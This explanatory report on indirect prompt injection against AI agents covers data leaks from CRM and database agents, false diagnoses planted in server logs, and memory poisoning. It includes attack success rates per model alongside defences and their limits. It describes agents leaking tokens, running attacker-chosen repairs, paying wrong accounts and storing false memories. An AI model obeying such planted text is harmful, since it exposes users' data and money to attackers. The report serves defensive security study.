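Zenity Labs, the research team at another agent security company, Zenity, reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published it on 24 September. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, summarises the report. The attacker submitted a lead through Web-to-Lead without logging in. The lead contained instructions for Agentforce to look up company names and deal sizes when it later processed the record. Zenity noted that the attacker could have requested any data the agent's query tool could reach, which typically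 includes accounts and contacts.

This time the attack got past the Trusted URLs check itself. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences. The agent could therefore put CRM data into the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the employee's browser sent the data when it loaded the image. Even after the data had left, Agentforce could display a notice that security policies had blocked the content.

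Slack, a workplace chat program, gave attackers a second way to extract the data. It automatically fetches linked pages to build previews, so the data left as soon as the link appeared in a message. A third flaw let Agentforce reply in Slack threads without the user's confirmation and without clearly showing who had started the message. An outsider could use this flaw to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, under the name of an agent colleagues trusted.

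The malicious lead also remained in the database, where every new query about it gave the instructions another chance to work.

Salesforce repaired the URL check on 18 August, according to Poireault, and Zenity confirmed the repair the next day. Zenity confirmed the labelling of Slack messages on 20 August and the remaining fixes by 21 September. Risky Slack actions now require the user's approval by default. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, found no sign in the public material that real attackers had exploited the vulnerability. This is limited reassurance, because a leak of this kind can look like an ordinary image request.

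### What the fixes changed

After ForcedLeak, Salesforce used a list of URLs to restrict where an agent's output could go. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the company described the list as a control that works "after a successful prompt injection", which implies that Salesforce expected some planted instructions to succeed. SalesBleed confirmed that text in a lead could still direct the agent's queries almost nine months after enforcement began.

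The Slack approval step does more than block a route for data to leave, since it lets an employee stop the agent from posting. But the employee can step in only after the planted text has influenced what the agent proposes. None of the fixes that Salesforce, Noma or Zenity described changes how the agent interprets a record. Salesforce may have made such changes without announcing them, but anyone running Agentforce would be unwise to assume so.

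Fixing the software doesn't remove what attackers have already stored, either. Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called Noma's attack a classic example of the "lethal trifecta" in *ForcedLeak*. He had introduced the phrase in June 2025 to describe an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Whoever supplies the content may then be able to make the agent collect the data and send it. If any of the three is missing, this kind of leak fails.

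An attacker can also retrieve stolen data through the database itself. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis built a demonstration support desk on Supabase, a hosted database service. A developer had connected Cursor, an AI code editor, to the database through an account that bypassed its rules about who could see which rows. An attacker opened a support ticket containing instructions for Cursor's agent. When the developer asked to see the latest tickets, the agent followed the instructions, reading a table of secret access tokens and copying them into the ticket as a reply. The attacker could then read the tokens on the support page.

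A URL filter would not have stopped the leak, because the data left through the support desk's normal display. Supabase recommended read-only connections, which would have stopped the agent from writing the reply. It also began wrapping query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions inside them. This addresses how the agent reads records, but it relies on the model giving more weight to the wrapper than to the ticket.

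Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a similar problem in ServiceNow, which companies use to manage support requests. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how an instruction in a ticket led the agent reading it to call other agents, which could read customer records and send email. ServiceNow said the system was working as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned customers. Costello considers human approval the only fix, but limiting which agents can call each other seems to be another, since an agent that sorts tickets could do its job without being able to call one that sends email.

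| Case | Untrusted content | Private data within reach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Description field of a public form | Other leads' email addresses | Image on an expired but trusted domain |
| SalesBleed | The same kind of form | Leads and accounts | Image address that passed the URL check; Slack link preview |
| Supabase demonstration | Support ticket | Secret access tokens | Reply in the attacker's own ticket |
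| ServiceNow test | Support ticket | Other people's tickets and CRM records | Email from another agent |

Routes for leaking data are difficult to keep closed. Zenity traces leaks through image links back to June 2023. In June 2025, EchoLeak used the same idea against Microsoft 365 Copilot, sending data out through a trusted Microsoft domain. In January 2026, Willison described a leak from the email program Superhuman, which allowed images from a Google domain. Google Forms uses the same domain and saves data sent to it as part of a web address. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

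Untrusted content is no easier to remove, because a sales agent's job is to read enquiries. Of the three, the private data is therefore the most promising to restrict.

### Narrower queries

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its current task requires. For database queries, this involves limiting which rows and columns the agent can read and whether it can change anything.

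Suppose the fictional Northgate has 20,000 leads, and a salesperson asks the agent to summarise one of them. If the agent has a general query tool, an attacker who planted an instruction in that lead could try to make it collect all 20,000 email addresses. If the tool returns only the lead open on the salesperson's screen, the agent can't use it to retrieve the others. The software must take the lead's number from the screen, not from the model, because planted text could cause the model to supply a different number. Through this tool, an attacker could then extract only their own enquiry and whatever staff had added to it. Hiding staff notes from the agent would reduce that further.

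The restriction makes it harder to answer other questions sales staff have, such as how many enquiries came from Leeds last month or which past customers had a similar problem. A separate tool can answer the first question by returning only a count. The second requires the agent to read many records, any of which may contain planted text. Northgate could allow such searches only in sessions where the agent cannot send messages or load images. It could also use a design that prevents text in the records from determining the agent's actions.

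Read-only access protects the records themselves. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Zenity used crafted CRM entries to redirect customer contacts in Salesforce's Einstein AI product to attacker-controlled domains, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

The damage would come later, when staff wrote to customers at the altered addresses, so no data had to leave the system at the time. An agent with read-only access to contacts can't change the addresses, even if it tries to follow instructions in a record.

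### False facts that need no command

The altered contacts are an example of false information in a record, which an outsider can often supply directly. Suppose someone pretending to be a customer of the invented company Northgate submits a refund form and enters a new bank account number where the form asks for one. The support agent finds a valid order, follows the refund policy and pays the wrong person. The attacker might instead add an order note claiming that the finance team has already approved a refund without the boiler being returned.

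The lethal trifecta doesn't cover these cases, because the agent reveals nothing and needs only the authority to pay, not a way to send data out. Better resistance to planted instructions wouldn't help much, because the agent is following its real instructions using false information.

Narrow query permissions also give little protection here, because the agent needs to read the order and refund details to do its job. Limits on what it can change or spend are more useful. If the agent can pay refunds of up to £200 without approval, one false record can cost no more than £200, although an attacker may submit several.

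*Typed fields* accept only one kind of value, such as a date, a number or a choice from a list. They work well against planted instructions, because a delivery date field can't hold a request to export customer records. A short text field gives weaker protection. Noma found 40 characters too few for its multi-step instructions, but a short claim such as "Approved by finance" takes only 19.

A typed field can check the form of a value but not its truth, so it would accept an attacker's bank account number as valid. Typed fields do help with approvals if the company also controls who can set those fields. Northgate could store each approval, with the approver's name, the order and the amount, in a field that only its approval system can write to. The payment tool should read that field itself before it pays. If it relied on the agent to report whether an approval existed, a false order note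 could still mislead the agent, and the tool could then make a payment nobody had approved.

Only the customer can supply their bank details, so any change needs to be confirmed through a second channel. Criminals were sending accounts departments false changes of bank details long before AI agents existed, and the usual precaution is to phone the customer or supplier on a number already on file. A number given on the same form as the new details doesn't help, because the attacker may answer it. Even the number on file may be unsafe if someone could have changed it through an earlier form without a check. An attacker could change the phone number in January and the bank account in March, so Northgate would have to verify both changes.

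The extra work can be modest. If the invented company pays 400 refunds a month and 12 involve new bank details, ten-minute calls would take two hours a month. The same check stops a planted instruction to pay a new account, because the payment waits for the customer's confirmation regardless of why the agent requested it. It would not have stopped ForcedLeak, where the agent changed no bank details and the data leaked as soon as the browser loaded an image.

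## Logs and telemetry: text outsiders write by causing events

A web form invites strangers to write something, whereas a server log picks up their words as a side effect of recording what happened.

*Telemetry* is the data that a computer system records about its own operation. It includes logs, which are text records of events such as errors; metrics, which are measurements over time, such as failed requests per minute; and traces, which follow one request through several programs. Programs usually log what a visitor sent, because engineers need to see it to work out why a request failed. The log still looks machine-made because the program supplies its layout and most of its wording.

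This invented line shows a failed login at the fictional Northgate:

```
2026-11-12 09:21:10 [error] login failed: user "pat.jones" not found, client 203.0.113.7, page "/account/login", came from "https://example.com/boilers", browser "Mozilla/5.0"
```

| Part of the line | How much an outsider controls |
|---|---|
| The time, "[error]", "login failed" and the field names | Only when the event happens and which kind of error it is |
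| pat.jones | Everything: the visitor can type any text |
| 203.0.113.7 | A little: the visitor can connect from elsewhere, but the value is always a network address |
| /account/login | Little here, because only the login page produces this error; a "page not found" error would record any address the visitor requested |
| https://example.com/boilers and Mozilla/5.0 | Everything: a browser normally fills these in, but a visitor can use a program that sends any text instead |

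Security engineers have long known a version of this problem. OWASP's *Log Injection*, a page from a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, warned that unchecked user input could let an attacker forge log entries. Attackers usually do this by entering a line break followed by text in the log's format. GitHub's *Log Injection* therefore recommends removing line breaks from user input. That prevents fake lines, but an English sentence entered as a username passes through unchanged.

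PointGuard AI, a security company, describes a flaw in OpenClaw, one of the agent programs that Dash and colleagues tested. Anyone who could connect to OpenClaw could, without logging in, send long text in place of a browser identifier. OpenClaw wrote that text to logs that an agent might later read while debugging. Its developers have fixed the flaw.

### Agents that diagnose and repair

AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, is software that automates work such as finding and repairing faults. An AIOps agent typically starts when a monitoring tool raises an alert, for example because a website has returned too many "page not found" errors in a minute. The agent queries logs, metrics and traces over several rounds, decides on a cause, and either proposes a repair to an engineer or carries it out. Some agents start when someone files a ticket, and others run on a schedule.

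Alerts can let an attacker prompt the agent to read planted text, which the other stores don't allow. A visitor who plants text in a log can also request a few hundred missing pages, which may set off the alert that sends the agent to read the log. Someone who plants a post in a help forum has to wait for a customer to ask the right question.

### Errors that carry a false diagnosis

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) built a tool called AIOpsDoom to test this attack. They assumed an attacker with no account on the target's internal systems and no knowledge of its agent, model or logs.

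AIOpsDoom first explores the public website and lists the pages and forms that accept input. It then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in one field after another, including fields that visitors don't normally see. It also requests pages that don't exist. The attacker doesn't need to know which fields the target records, because the tool tries them all. In a run against SocialNet, a test social network, 120 requests left 29 telemetry entries containing the text.

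The planted text offers a plausible explanation for the errors and a repair that would weaken the system. The attacker can make the explanation fit because the requests that plant the text also produce the errors. When the agent checks the metrics, it finds a real rise in errors.

In one demonstration, the planted text blamed the errors on the web server's version and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker had chosen. The agent examined several metrics, reached the web server's log at its fifth step, and adopted both the diagnosis and the repair. It also looked up the server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to its report. That detail would make the false diagnosis more convincing to an engineer.

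Such text is somewhere between a planted fact and a planted instruction. It may name a command, but the agent runs the command because it treats the text's diagnosis as true, much as it might issue a refund because of a false approval note in a customer record.

### How often it worked

Pasquini and colleagues tested agents on three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that imitates real computer operations: an online shop, a hotel booking system and SocialNet. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three repairs: adding an untrusted software source, returning a program to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and repair five times, for a total of 180 trials.

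A trial counted as successful if the agent's proposed or completed repair matched the attacker's. Another model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 decisions they checked by hand. On average, 90% of attacks succeeded.

The success rate was 97% on SocialNet, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel system. The hotel system recorded outsiders' text only in traces, as part of web addresses that replace spaces and punctuation with codes, and agents often ignored the garbled text. On the shop, AIOpsDoom produced only about 5.5 tainted entries per 100 requests, but the attack usually worked. A low chance that any one request reaches the log gives little protection, because an attacker can easily send many requests.

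Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. The hardest combination to attack was Flash with GPT-4.1, where 82% of attacks succeeded. When that combination ran on a schedule, without an alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials. Pasquini and colleagues first released the paper in August 2025, and both models are now well behind the best available, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

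### Why open commands and detectors failed

To test whether the false diagnosis mattered, the researchers replaced it with ten standard prompt injections from public sources, each followed by the same harmful repair. They used SocialNet, ReAct and GPT-4o, the easiest conditions for the attacker. No attempt succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of runs, and in 43% it ignored the text and reported an unrelated cause.

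Pasquini and colleagues argue that false diagnoses worked better because they offered the agent a quick way to finish its task, whereas open commands required it to abandon the task. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Several of the standard injections were requests to play a fictional character or help with a novel, which would look odd in a server log. A command that fitted the setting might have worked better.

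Detectors had the opposite weakness. None of the three tested flagged harmless text, but Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 missed every false diagnosis, and DataSentinel, a research detector, caught 15%. Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, attribute the failures to the detectors being trained for a different kind of attack.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) found that log formatting can also hide attacks from detectors. Shah embedded 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's detector and an open-source detector each caught one, and Google's caught none. The same detectors recognised the attacks when Shah removed the log formatting. Timestamps, error levels and program names seem to make a planted command look like ordinary maintenance.

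### Replacing outsiders' text field by field

Logs have a structure that emails and forum posts lack, so a defence can work without recognising attacks. Before the agent sees a log, AIOpsShield, also by Pasquini and colleagues, replaces every value that an outsider could have written.

During setup, the defender runs AIOpsDoom's exploration and request tools against their own application, using a harmless marker word in place of the attacker's text. An outsider can write wherever the marker appears in the telemetry. For each entry containing the marker, AIOpsShield builds a template that separates the fixed wording from the variable fields, and it labels the fields that contained the marker as untrusted. For loosely structured logs, a language model writes the templates, and AIOpsShield tests them on random strings and asks the model to correct any that fail.

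When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield swaps each untrusted value for a label and a number. For the invented line above, the agent would see something like this:

```
2026-11-12 09:21:10 [error] login failed: user User#12 not found, client 203.0.113.7, page "/account/login", came from Referrer#4, browser Browser#9
```

The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one username had 50 failed logins. The original log doesn't change, and engineers can read it in full. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar separation to save storage, in which records hold identifiers and labels and point to the full content.

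The tool created 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. This is good evidence that replacing the text works, but weaker evidence that the setup finds every field that needs replacing, because the same AIOpsDoom tools identified the fields and carried out the attacks. An attacker with a different tool might find a field the defender missed. The researchers argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read the application's source code and add to the list.

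To test whether AIOpsShield makes an agent worse at ordinary tasks, Pasquini and colleagues gave a Flash agent 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, three times each, with no attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference too small to be meaningful. However, every task involved either a wrong network port or a missing database user, so the test did not cover faults caused by an outsider's input.

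Some faults do depend on what a visitor typed. Suppose the order form at the fictional Northgate fails whenever a surname contains an apostrophe. With AIOpsShield, the agent would see only that orders from User#12, User#15 and User#31 had failed, and could not tell that all three surnames contained an apostrophe. The defender could attach safe facts to each label, such as the length of the value and whether it contains punctuation, but would have to choose those facts in advance.

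Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the templates can contain mistakes and that some logs have too little structure for any template. A malicious tool or a compromised software supplier could also still mislead the agent, because AIOpsShield protects only telemetry. New versions of an application may introduce new error messages, so the operator should repeat the setup after each release.

### When an outsider writes the whole report

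Field-level replacement works only if the remaining fields contain enough information for the job. Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications, is a harder case because an outsider can write most of a report. A website's code contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers send error reports to Sentry. Anyone can copy the key and use it to send false reports, which gives outsiders direct write access.

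In June 2026, the security company Tenet showed how attackers could use this against coding agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, a false report could imitate the layout of Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent ran the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Tenet, which sells protection for AI agents, reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also counted 2,388 organisations with usable keys. These organisations could receive false reports, but they don't necessarily let an agent act on them.

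The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry declined to change the underlying design, calling a fix at the root "technically not defensible". Sentry blocked one particular string instead. Replacing the whole error message would be more thorough, but it would remove most of what the developer wants the agent to read.

### Why success rates range from 0% to 90%

Later studies of logs have produced very different figures. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced LogInject, a set of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, for testing models that help security teams summarise logs and investigate alerts. Seymour points out in *Poisoning the SOC* that attackers write much of what such teams read.

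LogInject has four attack goals: hiding activity, raising false alarms, extracting information and taking control of the output. The average success rate across three production models was 83.4%, and the maximum was 88.2%. Attacks that spread the planted text over several entries, to avoid filters that examine one entry at a time, still succeeded 76.4% of the time. A combination of input filters, firmer prompts and output checks reduced attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% still succeeded.

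Shah's April 2026 study tested eight models as cloud debugging agents that could issue commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. The main figure counts only trials in which the first dangerous command the agent tried matched the planted one word for word. A second figure counts any dangerous command, and a third gives the same count for harmless logs.

| Model | Planted command, word for word | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
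|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The choice of model clearly matters, since success rates ranged from 0% to 86% on the same logs under the same definition of success. But the 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts only the planted command. In 31 of 160 trials it issued some other dangerous command, which it never did with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Shah's software ended each of those trials there, so nobody can tell whether the model would have gone on to issue the planted command. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, although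 it did sometimes issue the attacker's own.

The definition of a successful attack matters most when a model changes the planted command. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted command as suspicious, removed an address that would have received stolen data, and issued the rest. A word-for-word test counts that as resistance, even though the remaining command would have changed a setting on a live system. Pasquini and colleagues, who checked whether the repair was equivalent, would probably have counted a similar result as a successful attack.

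Both studies tested GPT-4o, which helps to separate the model's effect from the method's. GPT-4o adopted the attacker's repair in 96% of trials by Pasquini and colleagues, but issued a dangerous command in 62.5% of Shah's. The gap is more than 30 points even under the looser of Shah's definitions. Part of it may come from counting proposals as well as actions, and part from differences in the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues fitted the text to each application, repeated it across many entries and caused real errors to support it. Shah's logs included crude attacks as well as disguised ones. GPT-4o resisted one crude attack in all five attempts and followed one disguised as a standard procedure in all five.

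Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found summaries of security logs much easier to manipulate than classifications or recommended repairs. LogInject's high rates therefore don't show how often an agent would run a harmful command. They also aren't typical of all tests on security logs. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* recorded 362 successes in 2,250 runs (16%) across five open models that summarised such logs under nine conditions.

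Newer models have done well against simple attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), Gemini 4 never dismissed a security alert because of planted text, and a smaller model, flash-lite, did so once. The researchers used fixed phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and call this a weak test. GPT-4o had already resisted such phrases in the comparison by Pasquini and colleagues, but it accepted nearly every false diagnosis. Gemini 4's result therefore gives little reason to expect it to reject a false diagnosis.

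An agent's instructions can also change how often it issues a planted command. When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not carry out repairs, Llama still issued the command in 30% of trials, but every other model did so in less than 2%. Tenet's agents, by contrast, ran the attacker's code even when told to ignore untrusted data. Shah's rule is much clearer, because ignoring untrusted data requires the agent to work out which data is untrusted.

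Removing the ability to make repairs is safer than either instruction. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a DevOps Agent that reads logs but can't change a customer's systems, except by opening tickets and support cases. AWS also asks customers to connect only trusted data sources, which is hard to do with a log of failed requests from the public. A false diagnosis could still reach an engineer in a ticket. At the invented Northgate, that ticket might combine the attacker's explanation with a correct server version the agent had looked up itself, and the engineer would need to know the source of each part before acting on it.

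## Agent memory: how outside text becomes something the agent has learned

A server log keeps an outsider's words in fields that software can find and replace. Software can rarely do this with agent memory, because the agent has usually chosen and reworded what it saves. After a conversation, the support agent at the invented firm Northgate might note that a customer has a 2019 boiler and prefers phone calls. The note reads the same whether those details came from the customer, a colleague or a web page that the customer pasted in. This makes memory the main case of indirect write access.

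### What an agent keeps

Short-term memory is what the context window holds, and it disappears when the session ends. Long-term memory is what the agent saves elsewhere and can load in later sessions. Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types.

*Factual memory* holds statements about the user or the business, such as a preference or a refund policy. *Experience memory* holds records of past tasks, including the agent's actions and their results, so that the agent can repeat what worked. *Procedural memory* holds reusable sets of steps, called skills in some agents. An agent that has handled one warranty claim might save the steps and follow them for the next one.

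Procedural memory is the most valuable target for an attacker. A false fact influences the agent's reasoning, but the agent may still reach the right conclusion. If an attacker adds a step to a procedure, the agent carries out that step whenever it does the job.

### Four channels into memory

The same researchers identify four ways in which text gets into long-term memory.

| Channel | What triggers the write | Who or what decides the content | How an outsider influences it |
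|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request itself, which the agent stores as given | Puts such a request in a page, email or document the agent will read |
| Standing policy | Any content that seems to fit a rule such as "save useful information" | The model, applying the rule | Writes a false statement that looks worth keeping |
| Summarising, also called compaction | The context window fills up, or the session ends | The model, following a summarising prompt | Repeats a claim in several wordings, and adds enough length to set off the summary |
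| Turning a task into a procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task, recovers from an error or receives a correction | The model, judging what is reusable | Gets an extra step into the task, which the agent then saves with the others |

The first channel exists because users want an assistant to remember things when they ask it to, such as their shoe size. But the model may also obey such a request when it comes from a web page. In a variant, the planted text asks the agent to save something only if the user says "yes" or "sure". The agent summarises the document and asks whether the user wants anything else, and the user's "yes" to that question triggers the save.

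If an agent has a standing policy of saving useful information, outside text can enter its memory without containing a command to save it. OpenClaw's system prompt had a loosely worded policy of this kind, which didn't specify whose information counts. A false refund rule in a customer's email or an invented record of a past job can qualify as useful business knowledge. If the support agent at the fictional Northgate saves an account of a refund that "went through fine" without an order check, it may skip the check next time too.

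During compaction, the model picks out what matters from a long session, and it tends to treat repeated content as important. The outsider can also partly control when compaction happens, since a long enough document will fill the context window while the planted claim is still in it.

The fourth channel can entrench a harmful step. Some agents revise their procedures after each use and treat a run without errors as evidence that every step was right. A step that sends a copy of each warranty claim to an outside address produces no error, so it survives each revision, and later steps may come to depend on it.

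None of the four channels normally includes a check between the agent's decision to save something and the save itself.

### MPBench: one model in two agents

To measure how often these attacks work, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases. Each case gives the agent an ordinary task, such as reading an email or running a script, and hides the attack in the material. After the session, a separate judge model checks the agent's memory for the planted content or a paraphrase of it. If the judge finds either, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the answer or action reflects the planted content.

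The researchers tested OpenClaw and HERMES with their default settings. Both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so differences between them come from the surrounding software. On average, 34.25% of attempts to write to memory succeeded on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES.

The second measurement covers only cases in which the write succeeded, so multiplying it by the first gives the share of all attempts that changed a later session. For explicit commands, this is 18.25% × 44.23%, or about 8%, on OpenClaw and 42.67% × 86.33%, or about 37%, on HERMES. The columns headed "both" show the same calculation for the other attacks.

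| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Used later | Both | HERMES: written | Used later | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repeated claim, saved by compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False record of a past task | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
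| Extra step in a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% | 36% |

HERMES writes more because its policy on what to keep is much more permissive, and because it begins compaction at 2,200 characters, less than a page of text. It also creates procedures, which OpenClaw doesn't.

The way the agents read memory matters at least as much. HERMES copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is always present. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The two agents stored the commands that wait for a "yes" at similar rates, 68% and 76%, but those commands changed later behaviour in 9% of attempts on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES.

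Dash and colleagues compared two finished products and did not switch the features on and off one at a time, so each feature's exact contribution is unknown. They also used a single model. In the email, Slack and web browsing cases, the agent received the attack in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction not to trust it, which may have made those attacks harder than they would be in practice. However, the follow-up question always concerned the planted subject, which real users may never ask about, so the tests may also have made the attacks look more effective than they would be.

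### Detectors and disguised text

The researchers also tried four prompt injection detectors. The researchers counted commands and repeated claims as open attacks, and false facts, false records and extra procedure steps as disguised ones.

| Detector, as supplied | Open attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
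| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its guard, did best on both open and disguised attacks. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help, and the adapted version caught 74% of open attacks and 42% of disguised ones. Retraining PIGuard raised its score on disguised attacks to 47%, but it then flagged 5% of harmless text.

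False alarms matter because most of what an agent reads is harmless. Suppose the invented company Northgate receives 10,000 messages a month, and 20 of them contain a disguised false fact. At these rates, PromptArmor would catch eight or nine of the 20 and flag about 100 harmless messages, which an employee could review. CommandSans would catch about six and flag roughly 4,500 harmless messages.

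### One poisoned observation in five memory systems

MPBench follows each planted entry into one later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows entries for much longer, using 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task runs in a new session, so only memory connects it to earlier tasks. The researchers ran the sequences with five memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora.

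In most tests, the attacker plants text only once, at the end of a tool's output in the first task, and every later task is benign. In the banking sequences, the attacker wants the agent to transfer $10 to a particular account.

When the first task ends, the memory system processes a record of the session. A-MEM saves the session as a note, adds keywords and links it to similar notes. Graphiti also saves the session, and extracts a network of facts about how people, accounts and other things are related. Before the next task, A-MEM returns up to five notes, which can include long stretches of the original text. Graphiti returns up to ten of the extracted facts, but not the saved session.

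If the agent now makes the transfer, the memory system also saves a record of this second session, which includes the payment. Later searches may find either entry or both, and two entries can make an attacker's payment look like an established routine.

The table shows what happened to the text in 93 sequences run with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, each limited to one kind of work. "Tuned" text is text that another model rewrote to suit the particular memory system.

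| Stage | A-MEM, plain text | Graphiti, plain text | A-MEM, tuned text | Graphiti, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In memory after the first task | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Later tasks that retrieved it | 90% | 33% | 93% | 31% |
| Share of those retrievals that included a copy | 40% | 18% | 63% | 37% |
| Agent did what the attacker wanted, when retrieved | 23% | 23% | 47% | 30% |
| Agent did what the attacker wanted, all later tasks | 21% | 8% | 44% | 9% |
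| Sequences in which this happened at least once | 46% | 25% | 71% | 30% |

With plain text, the agent was equally likely to act on the planted text in both systems once it had been retrieved, so the whole difference between 21% and 8% came from retrieval. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word but left it out of the facts it returned. Someone who inspected only the stores would have judged the two systems equally compromised.

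Graphiti's advantage may be narrower than it looks, because a network of facts is poorly suited to storing an instruction to send money but well suited to storing a false refund period. Discarding detail also weakens recall. In a separate test of how well the systems remembered old conversations, the agent answered 77% of questions correctly with A-MEM and 70% with Graphiti. The systems also return different amounts of text, so Yang and colleagues compared complete products rather than isolating a single design choice.

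The copies make clean-up harder. With tuned text in A-MEM, 63% of poisoned retrievals contained a copy, so deleting the original entry would have left planted text in most of them. The original was absent from 13% of poisoned retrievals.

### What fifty sessions of ordinary history changed

Those agents began with an empty memory, unlike an agent in daily use. In another test, the researchers first loaded an average of 48 sessions of harmless conversation, about 500 messages, and then ran sequences that mixed all four kinds of work. The table compares the results of these sequences with and without the history.

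| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved planted text: no history | With history | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it: no history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% | 38% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13% | 5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 56% | 8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% | 19% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74% | 44% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The history barely affected whether the planted text got into memory, but it gave that text more competition when the system searched. With A-MEM and Memora, the agent acted on the planted text about 12% of the time when it was retrieved, much as before.

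Letta had the worst result when it started with an empty memory and the best when it already held memories. It loads a small block of core memory into every session. In the empty-memory test, the planted text often got into that block, and the agent was still acting on it more than 30 tasks later. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to the block and how it summarises new material. A security test on a newly installed agent could therefore rank memory systems in the wrong order.

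An attack can also reach many users even if it rarely succeeds on any one task, and a single success is enough when it sends a payment to a stranger's account. With the history in place, Memora's agent acted on the planted text in only 5% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of the sequences.

### False memories that wait for a related question

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied fabricated memories about the user, such as a false preference for uploading all exported files to a certain address. They call the attack *sleeper memory poisoning* because the memory has no effect until a relevant task comes up.

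The first experiment tested whether false memories would be stored, using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory concerned how the assistant talks or what it recommends, and in 200 it concerned actions such as running code. When the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the memories about talk or recommendations and 91.5% of those about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

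Part of that gap comes from the software around the models. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when it used the document and memory arrangements of Claude or Gemini. Having a separate memory manager write the memories also reduced its rates, to 75% and 46.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still stored few of the action memories under more permissive arrangements, which suggests that its training also contributed.

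The researchers then tested retrieval and use separately, starting with false memories already in place. In the agent tasks, the outcome depended heavily on the subject.

| Later task | False memory retrieved | Agent acted on it, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the false memory | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

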